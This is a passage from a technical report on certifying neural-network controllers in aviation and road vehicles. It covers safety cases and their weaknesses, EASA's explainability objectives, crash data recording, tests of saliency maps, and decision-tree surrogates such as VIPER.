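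- **Innocuity:** nothing in the product beyond its requirements has an unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show. Engineers could delete the stray landing-gear branch in section 1, but nobody can point to the part of a network that might follow tyre marks. The team therefore treats any network behaviour that could contribute to an accident as a failure condition, even an ordinary wrong answer to an unfamiliar image. A requirement must then address each failure condition they identify, either in the network's software or in the system that uses its output.

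A single network cannot detect its own errors, so the design has three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system compares the three estimates and must report a failure if they all disagree for ten cycles in a row. If a cycle lasted a tenth of a second, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second would cover 50 metres before the warning. Three networks trained on the same images might also produce the same wrong position, and the system would then give no warning. Paul and colleagues call the redundancy a simple notional example.

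The evidence is thin for a level A system. The team used an existing network trained on 179,327 simulated images of one runway, all from a camera on the right wing and shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Its errors on test images were four to six times larger at night than in the three daytime conditions. For a version trained only on morning images, the error was about 45 times larger at night than in the morning. The error score adds the squared errors in distance and angle, so it doesn't show whether the network would meet a limit in metres. The team chose this system from four candidates, using a scoring method that gave no weight to existing verification evidence. The result is a list of what an applicant would have to prove, with a worked example of the hazard analysis and some of the requirements.

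The innocuity argument works only if the engineers have found every failure condition, which Paul and colleagues concede is hard to prove. Each network has a filter meant to block images unlike its training data, but nobody has a good definition of "unlike" for complex images. Paul and colleagues also list as open problems how to test whether a dataset is representative, how to detect a network's failures in operation, and how to assign a network a failure probability, as is done for a sensor. Without that probability, an applicant cannot show that the system meets the limit for catastrophic failures.

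### When the conclusion comes first

A manufacturer that writes a safety case has usually already decided to sell the product. It can choose the imaginary driver, the scenarios and which doubts to mention, and keep adjusting the argument until the product passes. This is easier when there are fewer fixed criteria. One proposal for the UN guidance on testing whether the system falls back safely dropped references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, and would instead encourage manufacturers to justify their choices.

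In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had no learned controller, but BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for it. In his 2009 official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and had treated preparing the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

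Fixed tests would not solve the problem, because manufacturers can design a product to pass them. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions while it ran. A company could do something similar without intending to cheat, by training its network on the published scenarios.

Independent assessment is the most obvious safeguard, and the UN regulation provides for it by having a public authority review the safety case. Its value depends on the assessor. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which according to Haddon-Cave supported the work without checking it properly. Applicants also have reasons to want less scrutiny, such as the cost of the review, which Tesla complained about to the RDW (section 6). An assessor of a learned controller also needs staff who understand training data, and enough access to run tests that the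 manufacturer did not choose.

Writing doubts into the case makes them harder to ignore. Paul and colleagues cite Späth and colleagues (2025), who used defeaters to examine arguments for three machine-learning systems. In the shuttle example, the doubt about the shortage of wheelchair users would stay on record until somebody answered it, and an investigator could later see who had accepted the answer. The manufacturer still writes the first list of doubts, so the assessor must be free to add to it.

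Reports from service can overturn an accepted safety case. Suppose the shuttle meets 20,000 pedestrians in its first year and its detector misses eight. At the claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, we would expect about two misses, and the chance of eight or more would be roughly 1 in 900. The claim is almost certainly false, and the operator should slow or stop the shuttle while engineers find out why.

This works only if somebody counts the pedestrians the detector misses. The detector cannot record them itself, so the shuttle needs a second sensor or people who review the recordings. The manufacturer and the regulator should also agree before launch how many misses would suspend the approval, because once the manufacturer has vehicles on the road it will have a strong incentive to explain the misses away.

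## Explanations of what the system did and why

A count of missed pedestrians can show that the shuttle's safety case was wrong, but not whether the network has trouble with wheelchairs, low sun or something nobody has thought of. The engineers need to know the cause before they can fix the fault, and an investigator needs to know it if a miss injures somebody.

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, which is guidance and not a rule, distinguishes two kinds of explainability according to who needs the information.

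Development explainability serves engineers, certifying authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators. An engineer might want to know whether a neural network locates the runway centreline by the paint or by tyre marks. Operational explainability serves the pilots, air traffic controllers and others who use the system. EASA's example is a system that can lower the undercarriage by itself. The crew should know before it does so, because this affects the aircraft's performance.

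### EASA's nine objectives for developers

Issue 2 sets out nine objectives for development explainability. They apply at every AI level, and EASA expects their depth to depend mainly on how critical the system is.

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone except end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | State what each group needs to have explained |
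| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Provide an indication of confidence with the model's output |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay inside the operational design domain |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within its specified limits |
| EXP-08 | Record what these monitors find |
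| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve them |

Six of the nine concern confidence, monitoring or recording. Only EXP-03 might lead anyone to examine how the network reaches its outputs, and it lets the developer choose the method.

EASA takes its suggested explanation methods from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on its second joint study with Daedalean. Some methods describe the whole model, for instance by finding the images that most strongly activate a given neuron, and others describe a single output. Of the latter, a saliency map highlights the pixels that influenced the output most, and a local approximation fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one input. EASA calls this material illustrative because it applies mainly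 to image networks, and EASA expects research to produce better techniques. An applicant therefore cannot treat a saliency map as an accepted means of compliance.

EASA states that explainability is "impractical" without learning assurance. This makes sense because an explanation of a badly tested network describes behaviour that nobody has reason to rely on. But EASA concedes that the W-shaped process may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex model, and it wants explanations to help fill that gap. Under EXP-02, they should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias, and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour, which is by far the hardest of the three.

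### Confidence and input monitoring

The confidence figure in EXP-04 is useful only if it matches how often the network is right. If a network gives 10,000 answers with 99 per cent confidence, about 100 should be wrong. If 300 are wrong, the network is overconfident, and a monitor that relies on the figure will let through three times as many errors as its designers expected.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that one image classifier's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 17 percentage points. A simple correction after training cut the gap to about 1 point. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that such corrections work less well when the inputs differ from those in training, which is when a pilot most needs the warning. EXP-05 partly covers this weakness with a separate check on the inputs. The check covers their distribution as well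 as their range, because each measurement can be normal while the combination is rare in the training data.

Monitoring whether a system is within its operational design domain can partly explain its output. The blog post on mefby.vercel.app reports that Proposed Issue 3 describes the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot say which rule produced an output, but they can say whether the system was operating in conditions it was built for. A crew often needs to know this, though it does not explain a wrong answer within those conditions.

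### What investigators can recover

The recording duties are the most detailed part of EASA's guidance on development explainability. The recordings support an airline's monitoring of its own operations, the manufacturer's continuing check on the product, and official accident investigations. The manufacturer might discover from them, for example, that conditions in service have drifted from those assumed in the design.

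Recording should start automatically, before or when the system starts operating. After an accident, investigators must be able to use the data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see where cooperation between the system and its user broke down. That may require recordings of voices or images of what the user did. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash.

Such data are particularly useful when the model is frozen. If the recorder has kept the camera images, investigators can run the same network on them again, changing one detail at a time to see what alters the output.

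In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Investigators could establish this because the software logged its successive classifications. A single network that turns video directly into driving commands may produce no intermediate results to log.

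Road rules require much less than EASA's guidance proposes. Since July 2024 every new car in the EU must have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data such as speed and braking around a crash. American rules specify what such a recorder must store if a car has one, and in December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending the recorded period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. UN Regulation 157 adds a log of when the automated system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. These records can show how fast the car was going and whether a person was in charge. None of the three rules requires cars to store camera images, and without them investigators may be unable to find out why a network missed a pedestrian.

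### What users need to know

EASA ties the need for operational explanations to how much authority the system has. The sublevels in the table divide the AI levels from section 2.

| AI level | EASA's example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | A better display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design practice |
| 1B, help with decisions | A recommended diversion | Enough to judge the recommendation |
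| 2A, cooperation | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for an approach | Feedback on what the system has decided or done |
| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss options and pursue a shared goal |
| 3A, supervised from a distance | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B, no human involved | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

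EASA sees a need for specific design criteria for explanations from Level 1B to Level 3A. Issue 2 contains the criteria for Levels 1B and 2, under which explanations should be clear, relevant, valid, suitably detailed and well timed. An explanation of a diversion might give the goal, the weather source and the weight given to each factor. A pilot dealing with an engine fire has no time to read this, so EASA accepts that in an emergency the explanation may come afterwards. Users should be able to ask for more detail. Their training also matters, because a pilot who has learned how the system works can often infer why it did something.

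Researchers are still developing systems that explain their decisions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes a decision aid for en-route traffic whose developers are still extending its explanation layer.

Explanations can also make users too trusting. EASA notes that a warning about a malfunction ought to lower trust, so a good explanation does not always make people more willing to follow the system. In experiments on text classification and exam questions, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Pilots are experts and may behave differently, but a developer should test explanations with both right and wrong advice. If pilots follow both equally often, the explanations are not helping them tell right advice from wrong.

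Under Objective EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests methods for making explanations clear, relevant and timely, but gives none for ensuring that they are valid. An explanation on a cockpit display could therefore be clear and timely but give a false reason, and the applicant would have to find its own way to rule that out.

### What the newer drafts keep

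EASA told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 would require organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. Operational explainability is meant to help users understand the system's limits and intervene safely.

According to the blog post, the proposed Issue 3 keeps the division between development and operational explainability, and full transparency about a deep network would be useless to a pilot in flight. EASA's announcement of the draft mentions no change to the explainability objectives. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities describes the explainability theme as information about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. A manufacturer could supply most of this information without examining the network's internal workings.

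Pilots' organisations want more. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), written with the international pilots' federation (IFALPA), also calls for transparent and explainable systems. Taken literally, ECA's condition would exclude most deep networks, whereas EASA lets a safety net make up for partial explainability (section 4). Pilots already fly with equipment whose inner workings they could not describe, but somebody at the manufacturer can, and ECA is right that a neural network removes that assurance.

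### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Their instructions for use must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output. Article 12 requires automatic logs for these systems.

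These duties mostly do not bind makers of aircraft and cars directly. For products covered by the EU's aviation laws (Article 108) and vehicle laws (Articles 107 and 109), the Act instead requires legislators to take its rules for high-risk systems into account when they write future sector legislation. The owner of a Tesla with FSD therefore cannot use Article 13 to demand an explanation of why the car braked.

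EASA is turning these requirements into its own specifications for aviation through NPA 2025-07. Waller's slides on the agency's plans, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list Article 13 beside the objectives for assessing ethics and mark one topic, users' interaction with AI, for transfer to the explainability objectives. Until EASA's proposal becomes law, the Act's transparency duties apply to aircraft only as instructions to rule-makers.

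### Military demands for traceable systems

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces set their own terms. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, require its systems to be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation are transparent and open to audit. This requirement is closer to EASA's training records than to traceability under DO-178C. Directive 3000.09 also requires a weapon's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators.

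Britain's Ministry of Defence made "understanding" one of its five principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must include ways to make this possible. The ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. For those, it must be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for the system.

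Both policies let the department that wants the system decide what counts as "appropriate". A commander needs to know where a weapon is likely to select the wrong target, and tests in which it could have done so are better evidence of this than a map of highlighted pixels. The Air Force's case for flying learned agents on the X-62A relied on safety trips and a pilot, not on explanations of the agents.

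### Do saliency maps show what the network computes?

In its simplest form, a saliency map scores each pixel by how steeply the network's output *y* changes with the pixel's brightness *x*ᵢ:

*s*ᵢ = |∂*y* ÷ ∂*x*ᵢ|

A high score means that a small change to that pixel would alter the output a lot. Maps of these scores tend to look speckled, so researchers have devised variants that produce cleaner pictures, which are easier to believe but may be less faithful to the network.

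In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, hardly changed when the later layers were random.

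In a second test, the team shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. The networks scored above 95 per cent on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. Some methods still produced maps that outlined the object. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, drew similar outlines. An engineer who saw such a map might conclude that the network was relying on the object, when the map mainly showed the edges in the image.

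A map can pass these tests and still rank the pixels incorrectly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues blanked out the pixels that each method ranked highest, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. Retraining mattered because the original network had never seen images with blanked-out pixels and might have failed for that reason alone.

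On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a network trained with a random 90 per cent of the pixels missing still reached about 64 per cent accuracy, compared with about 77 per cent on intact images. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain slopes, Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. Some methods that combine many noisy maps did better. A weakness of the test is that it measures how much information the pixels contain, which is not quite the same as what the original network relied on, because the new network may use clues that the original did not.

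An older test by engineers at Nvidia is closer to vehicle control and more favourable. Bojarski and colleagues (2017) had trained a network to steer a car from camera images, and their maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and parked cars. Shifting only the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had much less effect. This supports the maps because it checks them against the controller's behaviour. However, the test covered one method on the company's own network, and a real camera would not produce the shifted images.

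### Finding faults and proving their absence

The case for explanations is strongest when engineers use them to look for faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined an older kind of image classifier that recognised horses well in tests. Their heat maps highlighted a corner of the picture where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the same source tag. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it labelled the car a horse. The standard test set contained the same tags, so its accuracy score did not reveal the fault.

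*Explainable AI* (2026) bases its case for certification on this kind of benefit. It argues that "trust by performance" leaves a system's limits of validity, biases and failure modes poorly understood, and that adding explanations would give "trust by understanding", with better traceability and a chance to correct unsafe behaviour before it causes harm. The criticism of performance testing is fair, as the horse classifier shows. But explanations would provide these benefits only if they were accurate, and engineers can be sure of that only by testing them.

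Even an accurate explanation can miss a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that a runway network's confidence in having found the centreline is:

*y* = min(1, *p* + *t*)

Here *p* and *t* are the strength of the evidence from the paint and from tyre marks. On a dry runway *p* is 1 and *t* is 0.8, so *y* is at its maximum of 1. A small change in either leaves *y* at 1, so both slopes are zero and a saliency map highlights neither the paint nor the tyre marks. That map is correct, but it describes only the dry-runway image. If snow then hides the paint, *p* falls to zero and the network outputs a confidence of 0.8 based entirely on tyre marks.

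An engineer who suspected tyre marks could look for them in pictures of snow, but a fault that nobody suspects is harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on misleading clues and tested whether three types of explanation would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for clues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, which a vibrating aircraft camera could produce. Some also indicated that a network relied on a misleading clue when it did not.

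Explanations that reveal nothing suspicious are weak evidence for the "absence of unintended behaviours" that EASA lists among its goals. An explanation that does reveal something suspicious is much more useful, because it suggests an experiment. The runway engineers could erase the tyre marks from 1,000 images and measure how far the network's estimates move. If they move by 80 centimetres when the requirement allows an error of one metre, the network depends dangerously on the tyre marks, regardless of how good the explanation that prompted the test was. The engineers would have to repeat the experiment after retraining the network.

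## Interpretable surrogates

The explanation methods in section 8 mostly describe a network one output at a time. Engineers can instead study an interpretable surrogate, which is a simpler, readable model, such as a decision tree, built to imitate the whole network. What they prove or discover about the surrogate is evidence about the network only to the extent that the two match.

### Engineering surrogates

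Aircraft makers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast model, often a neural network, that replaces a slow physics simulation, such as one that predicts the loads on a wing. This kind of engineering surrogate is usually less readable than the model it replaces. The compressed collision-avoidance networks in section 3 are similar, because they replace a table that an engineer can read.

In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, EASA applies all its learning assurance objectives to engineering surrogates and adds two more. Under SU-01, the applicant should record how accurate the reference model is and how closely the surrogate matches it. Suppose a simulation predicts wing loads to within 3 per cent and a network matches the simulation to within 2 per cent. Comparing the network with the simulation would show only the 2 per cent, but the network's error relative to a real wing could be about 5 per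 cent.

Under SU-02, the applicant should identify, document and mitigate the uncertainty that the surrogate adds. EASA calls a surrogate that replaces a physics-based model "another step away from reality". The developer runs the simulation only at selected points to produce training data, so the surrogate may be wrong where behaviour changes abruptly between those points, as lift does when a wing stalls.

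EASA's guidance depends on how engineers use the surrogate. If they use it only to search for a good design, they can run the full simulation on the result and catch the surrogate's errors. If the surrogate supplies the final figures, EASA wants its accuracy to match the physics model's credibility, or wants something else to make up the difference.

An interpretable surrogate copies a network whose correctness is still in question, and a perfect copy would reproduce all the network's mistakes. A close match is therefore weaker evidence that the surrogate's outputs are right than it would be for an engineering surrogate, which copies a model that engineers have reason to trust.

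### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

A controller's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. A decision tree expresses a policy as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an obstacle is less than 40 metres away. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. Trees are hard to train directly by trial and reward, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train a neural network first and then fit a tree to it. Their method, VIPER, which they describe in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, works like this:

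1. The network controls a simulated machine or game. The program records each state that arises and the action the network chose.
2. The program draws a sample from these records, favouring states in which a wrong action would be costly.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the sample.
4. The tree takes over the controls. The program records the states that now arise, with the action that the network would have chosen in each, and adds them to the records.
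5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is necessary because an imperfect tree drifts into situations the network never encountered, and the tree needs examples of what to do there.

For step 2, let *V*(*s*) be the total reward the network can expect from state *s* onwards. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total if the controller first takes action *a* and the network then carries on as usual. The weight of a state is the cost of the worst possible action:

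*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), taken over all actions *a*

Suppose the network predicts a score of 100 points on an empty road, or 98 if the car takes the worst action. Close behind a stopped lorry, it predicts 90 points, or 10 with the worst action. The weights are the differences, 2 and 80, so the lorry record is 40 times as likely to be sampled.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem to show why counting a policy's disagreements with the best policy is not enough to judge it. In a 300-step version, one policy matches the best policy on all but one step and scores nothing, while another matches it on only one step and scores more than 299 of the 300 available points.

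### What the trees achieved

The experiments used games and simple simulated machines. For the video game Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of 10 games and produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and actions together). The tree scored the maximum of 21, as did the network. DAGGER, the older method VIPER builds on, treats all disagreements alike and needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The network played from screen images, while the tree received positions and speeds as numbers, so the tree's score does not measure perception.

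Trees are much easier to verify than networks. The team picked five game states and calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed, which took less than three seconds per state. Reluplex, the verifier from section 3, did a less precise version of the calculation on a comparable network. It took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

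The team also built a simplified Pong, with one paddle and exact equations of motion, to try to prove that a tree never misses the ball. The tree had 31 nodes and got the maximum score over 50 games, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss. The team could fix this either by adding a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

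The original network did not have this flaw, though Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether it has others. The proof about the repaired tree does not apply to the network.

For balancing a pole on a moving cart, a decision tree with a single question got a perfect score. The solver proved that the pole stays up, but only for ten time steps and with simplified equations of motion. The team also tried to prove that the cart and pole settle over time, but found that they did not under either the tree or the network, because the reward had only required the pole not to fall. To get the proof, the team had to extract a new tree from a conventional controller.

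### Harder control tasks

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with trees on ten standard simulated tasks. The table gives average rewards for six of them (higher is better).

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (a jointed swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander, simple controls | 149 | 233 |
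| LunarLander, continuous controls | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (a walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did about as well as the networks on simple tasks, and better on one version of LunarLander. On the running and walking robots, they earned roughly half the networks' reward. Part of the loss may come from the cap on tree size, which the researchers set at 1,024 to save computation. In 2018 VIPER produced a HalfCheetah tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 96 per cent as much as its network, although that network scored less than half as much as the one in the table.

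On CartPole, the tree scored 2 per cent lower than the network. Since the network scored the maximum in every run, the tree must have failed in some runs, which for a safety assessor is a new kind of failure.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a tree of limited depth, copied from a neural network, completed its task every time, as the network did. It also examines side effects of the copying. A tree with a fixed command at the end of each branch can issue only a few different commands and may switch rapidly between them. The paper reports that the tree keeps outputs bounded when inputs are bounded, but this is a weak guarantee, since a car that swerves endlessly within its lane would also meet it.

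*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are not interpretable in practice, because people cannot do the calculations themselves. A single decision is easier to follow than the whole tree. In a tree 16 tests deep, an investigator has to check at most 16 conditions to see why the controller braked.

Programmatic policies are small programs that can be shorter than decision trees because they may contain formulas as well as conditions. A hypothetical program for following another car is: "If the gap is under 30 metres, brake at 4 m/s²; otherwise accelerate at 0.2 times the difference between the speed limit and the current speed." A tree would need many branches to approximate that formula. Verma and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for programs that imitated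 it. The programs drove more smoothly than the network and transferred better to new tracks. But Bastani and colleagues note that neural networks outperformed such programs even at balancing a pole.

### How much agreement is enough

Suppose a decision tree agrees with a network on 99.9 per cent of decisions, and the controller makes ten decisions a second. The two then disagree on 36 of the 36,000 decisions made each hour. Most of those disagreements may be harmless, but they are likely to come in clusters, because a situation in which the tree copies the network badly usually lasts for many decisions. If all 36 occur in a row, they last 3.6 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 72 metres.

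The percentage also depends on which states engineers measure it in. After its first round, VIPER adds states that arise when the tree is in control to its training data. That suits a tree that will replace the network, but a tree that explains the network has to match it in the states that arise when the network is in control.

By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, engineers would need about 10¹⁴ comparisons without a disagreement to show that disagreements occur less than once in a billion hours. Computers making 100 million comparisons a second could finish in two weeks, whereas flying would take 340,000 years. The result would hold only if the simulated situations resembled those in service. A tree small enough to read would almost certainly fail the test.

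### When safety carries over

Engineers can transfer a safety result from the surrogate to the network if they prove two things. Let *g*(*x*) be the surrogate's command for input *x*, *f*(*x*) the network's command, and *L* the largest safe command. For some margin *ε*, they must show that:

*g*(*x*) ≤ *L* − *ε* for every *x* ∈ *X*

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *ε* for every *x* ∈ *X*

If the surrogate's command never exceeds *L* − *ε* on a set of inputs *X*, and the network's command exceeds the surrogate's by at most *ε* on that set, then the network's command never exceeds *L* there. Agreement on a test set is not enough, because *X* has to contain every relevant input.

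The two-neuron steering network from section 3 returns a correction in degrees equal to the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, up to 1 degree. The correction must not exceed 1.5 degrees. A decision tree could imitate the network by returning 0.25 degrees within half a metre of the line and 0.75 degrees beyond that. The tree's two outputs show that it never exceeds 0.75 degrees, but applying a limit to the network also requires proof that the network stays close to the tree. Here the two differ by at most 0.25 degrees, so the network never exceeds 1 degree.

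To prove that the network is close to the tree, however, a verifier has to show that the network's output lies between 0.5 and 1 whenever the aircraft is more than half a metre from the line, and between 0 and 0.5 otherwise. Those bounds already imply that the output stays below 1.5, so the tree isn't needed to prove it.

Proving that a surrogate is close to the network requires proving something about the network itself, so all the difficulties from section 3 apply here too, including the lack of a method that is always fast. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that questions about extracted rules are also co-NP-hard for ReLU networks once the rules can combine linear inequalities.

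A surrogate is more useful when the safety property concerns a whole journey. Engineers can prove that the vehicle stays safe over many steps under any command within *ε* of the surrogate's. They then need to prove only that the network's command is within *ε* of the surrogate's at each single step, which is much easier than analysing the network over the whole journey. The taxiing benchmark in section 3 prepares for this kind of proof, with a linear formula as the surrogate.

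If the commands are "left", "right" and "stay", they cannot differ by a small amount, so engineers would have to prove which actions are safe in each situation and then show that the network always picks a safe one.

### Explaining, finding faults, monitoring and replacing

The evidence an applicant needs depends on how it uses the surrogate. A tree that explains the network must be faithful wherever people rely on the explanation. Cima and colleagues doubt that a simple approximation of a whole complex network can be both faithful and transparent. They think this is easier when the approximation only has to hold near a single input, as with the local approximations in section 8.

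A surrogate used to find faults can be less faithful to the network, because engineers can check each suspected fault on the network itself. If the Pong team had been looking for faults in the network, the tree's flaw would have been a false alarm that they could have ruled out with one test. A network fault that the tree fails to copy is more serious, because the tree gives engineers no reason to look for it.

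When used as a monitor, the tree runs beside the network and triggers a warning whenever the two disagree. At 36 disagreements an hour, users would soon ignore the warnings. Because the tree learned from the network, it will also repeat many of the network's mistakes, so the two may agree on a dangerous command. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* suggests using a tree as a "Safety Layer" for a car's path planning. If engineers prove the tree safe by itself, it could serve as the recovery controller in a simplex architecture (section 4). Its fidelity to the network would then be irrelevant, because the safety argument would depend on the monitor, the switch and the tree.

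If the tree replaces the network, the tree needs certification and nobody has to prove anything about the network. A tree is ordinary if-then code, so structural coverage works again. Testers can check, for example, that their tests reach all 16 leaves of the 31-node Pong tree. The tree restores traceability only in part, because its thresholds still come from training, and an engineer might struggle to justify why it brakes at 43.7 metres rather than 45. It is therefore still a learned controller, and learning assurance would presumably still apply.

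### The search for a precedent

We found no case in which a regulator accepted an interpretable surrogate as evidence about a network still in service. We searched EASA's guidance on surrogates and explanation methods, EASA's second joint report with Daedalean, and NASA papers on neural flight control. We did not search NPA 2025-07 or material from the FAA, road regulators or military authorities, and agreements on individual projects are often confidential, so whether any regulator has accepted such evidence remains an open question. Nothing in the documents we searched amounts to a refusal.

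The closest case is a NASA research programme that flew neural networks on a modified F-15. One network kept learning in flight so that it could adjust to changes such as a failed actuator. Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004) translated this type of network into if-then rules in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks Used in a Safety Critical Application*. One rule gives the range of a coefficient of the aircraft's pitching motion when the speed is between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, the altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234 feet, and two airflow angles are within narrow ranges.

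Darrah and colleagues compared the rules with the project's requirements documents. A rule that covered conditions outside the permitted flight envelope, for example, might mean that somebody had initialized the network with the wrong values. They also thought the rules could help where requirements were vague, such as a requirement for smooth transitions between flight conditions. Comparing the rules with the requirements restores some of the link between software and requirements that is lost in training.

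The evidence that the rules matched the network was weak. The rules agreed with the network on 82 per cent of cases in a test on a standard dataset of measurements from 150 iris flowers. The team had not settled how to measure accuracy on the flight data, which came from a simulator. Later rules matched one snapshot of such a network exactly, but a network that keeps learning soon differs from its snapshot. Darrah and colleagues also warned that a more exact description might be no easier to understand than the network's own parameters.

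This paper appeared after the first flights, and it presents rule extraction as research into verification, not as grounds for clearing the aircraft to fly. Williams reports results from flights with this type of network in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*. Taylor's 2006 book, *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, also includes a chapter titled "Rule Extraction as a Formal Method".

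In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the preparations for a later network on the same F-15. The team tested the software against written requirements, had pilots fly it in a simulator and added safety monitors. The first monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but after a sudden extreme command the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. A new monitor limited the peak to about 2.3 g. Their list of verification tests does not include extracted rules.

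EASA may say more in Proposed Issue 3, because the draft adds symbolic AI, which could include controllers made of readable rules. The agency's announcement does not mention surrogates.

### A case for partial credit

An applicant could ask for credit for individual rules without claiming that the whole tree matches the network. Each path through the tree gives a statement that a verifier can check on the network, such as "within these ranges of speed and distance, the network brakes." The 769-node Pong tree would give 385 such statements. Suppose a verifier proves 340, refutes 30 and runs out of time on 15. The applicant then has 340 readable, proven statements about the network, and testers can concentrate on the other 45 regions.

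These statements would resemble the detailed requirements that training did not produce. DO-178C already allows for derived requirements, which do not come from a higher-level requirement and which engineers must pass to the safety assessment. Together, the paths also cover every possible input, unlike the ten collision-avoidance properties in section 3.

This is a good argument, but the evidence would be the verifier's proofs, because the tree only supplies statements to prove. A true statement may also describe a fault, so somebody still has to judge whether the network ought to brake in those conditions. The 45 remaining regions may include the most dangerous ones. The method works only where the network's inputs are measurements a tree can use, which excludes raw camera images.

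### Starting with a readable model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and users cannot tell when. She also argues that interpretable models need not perform worse, particularly when the inputs are meaningful measurements.

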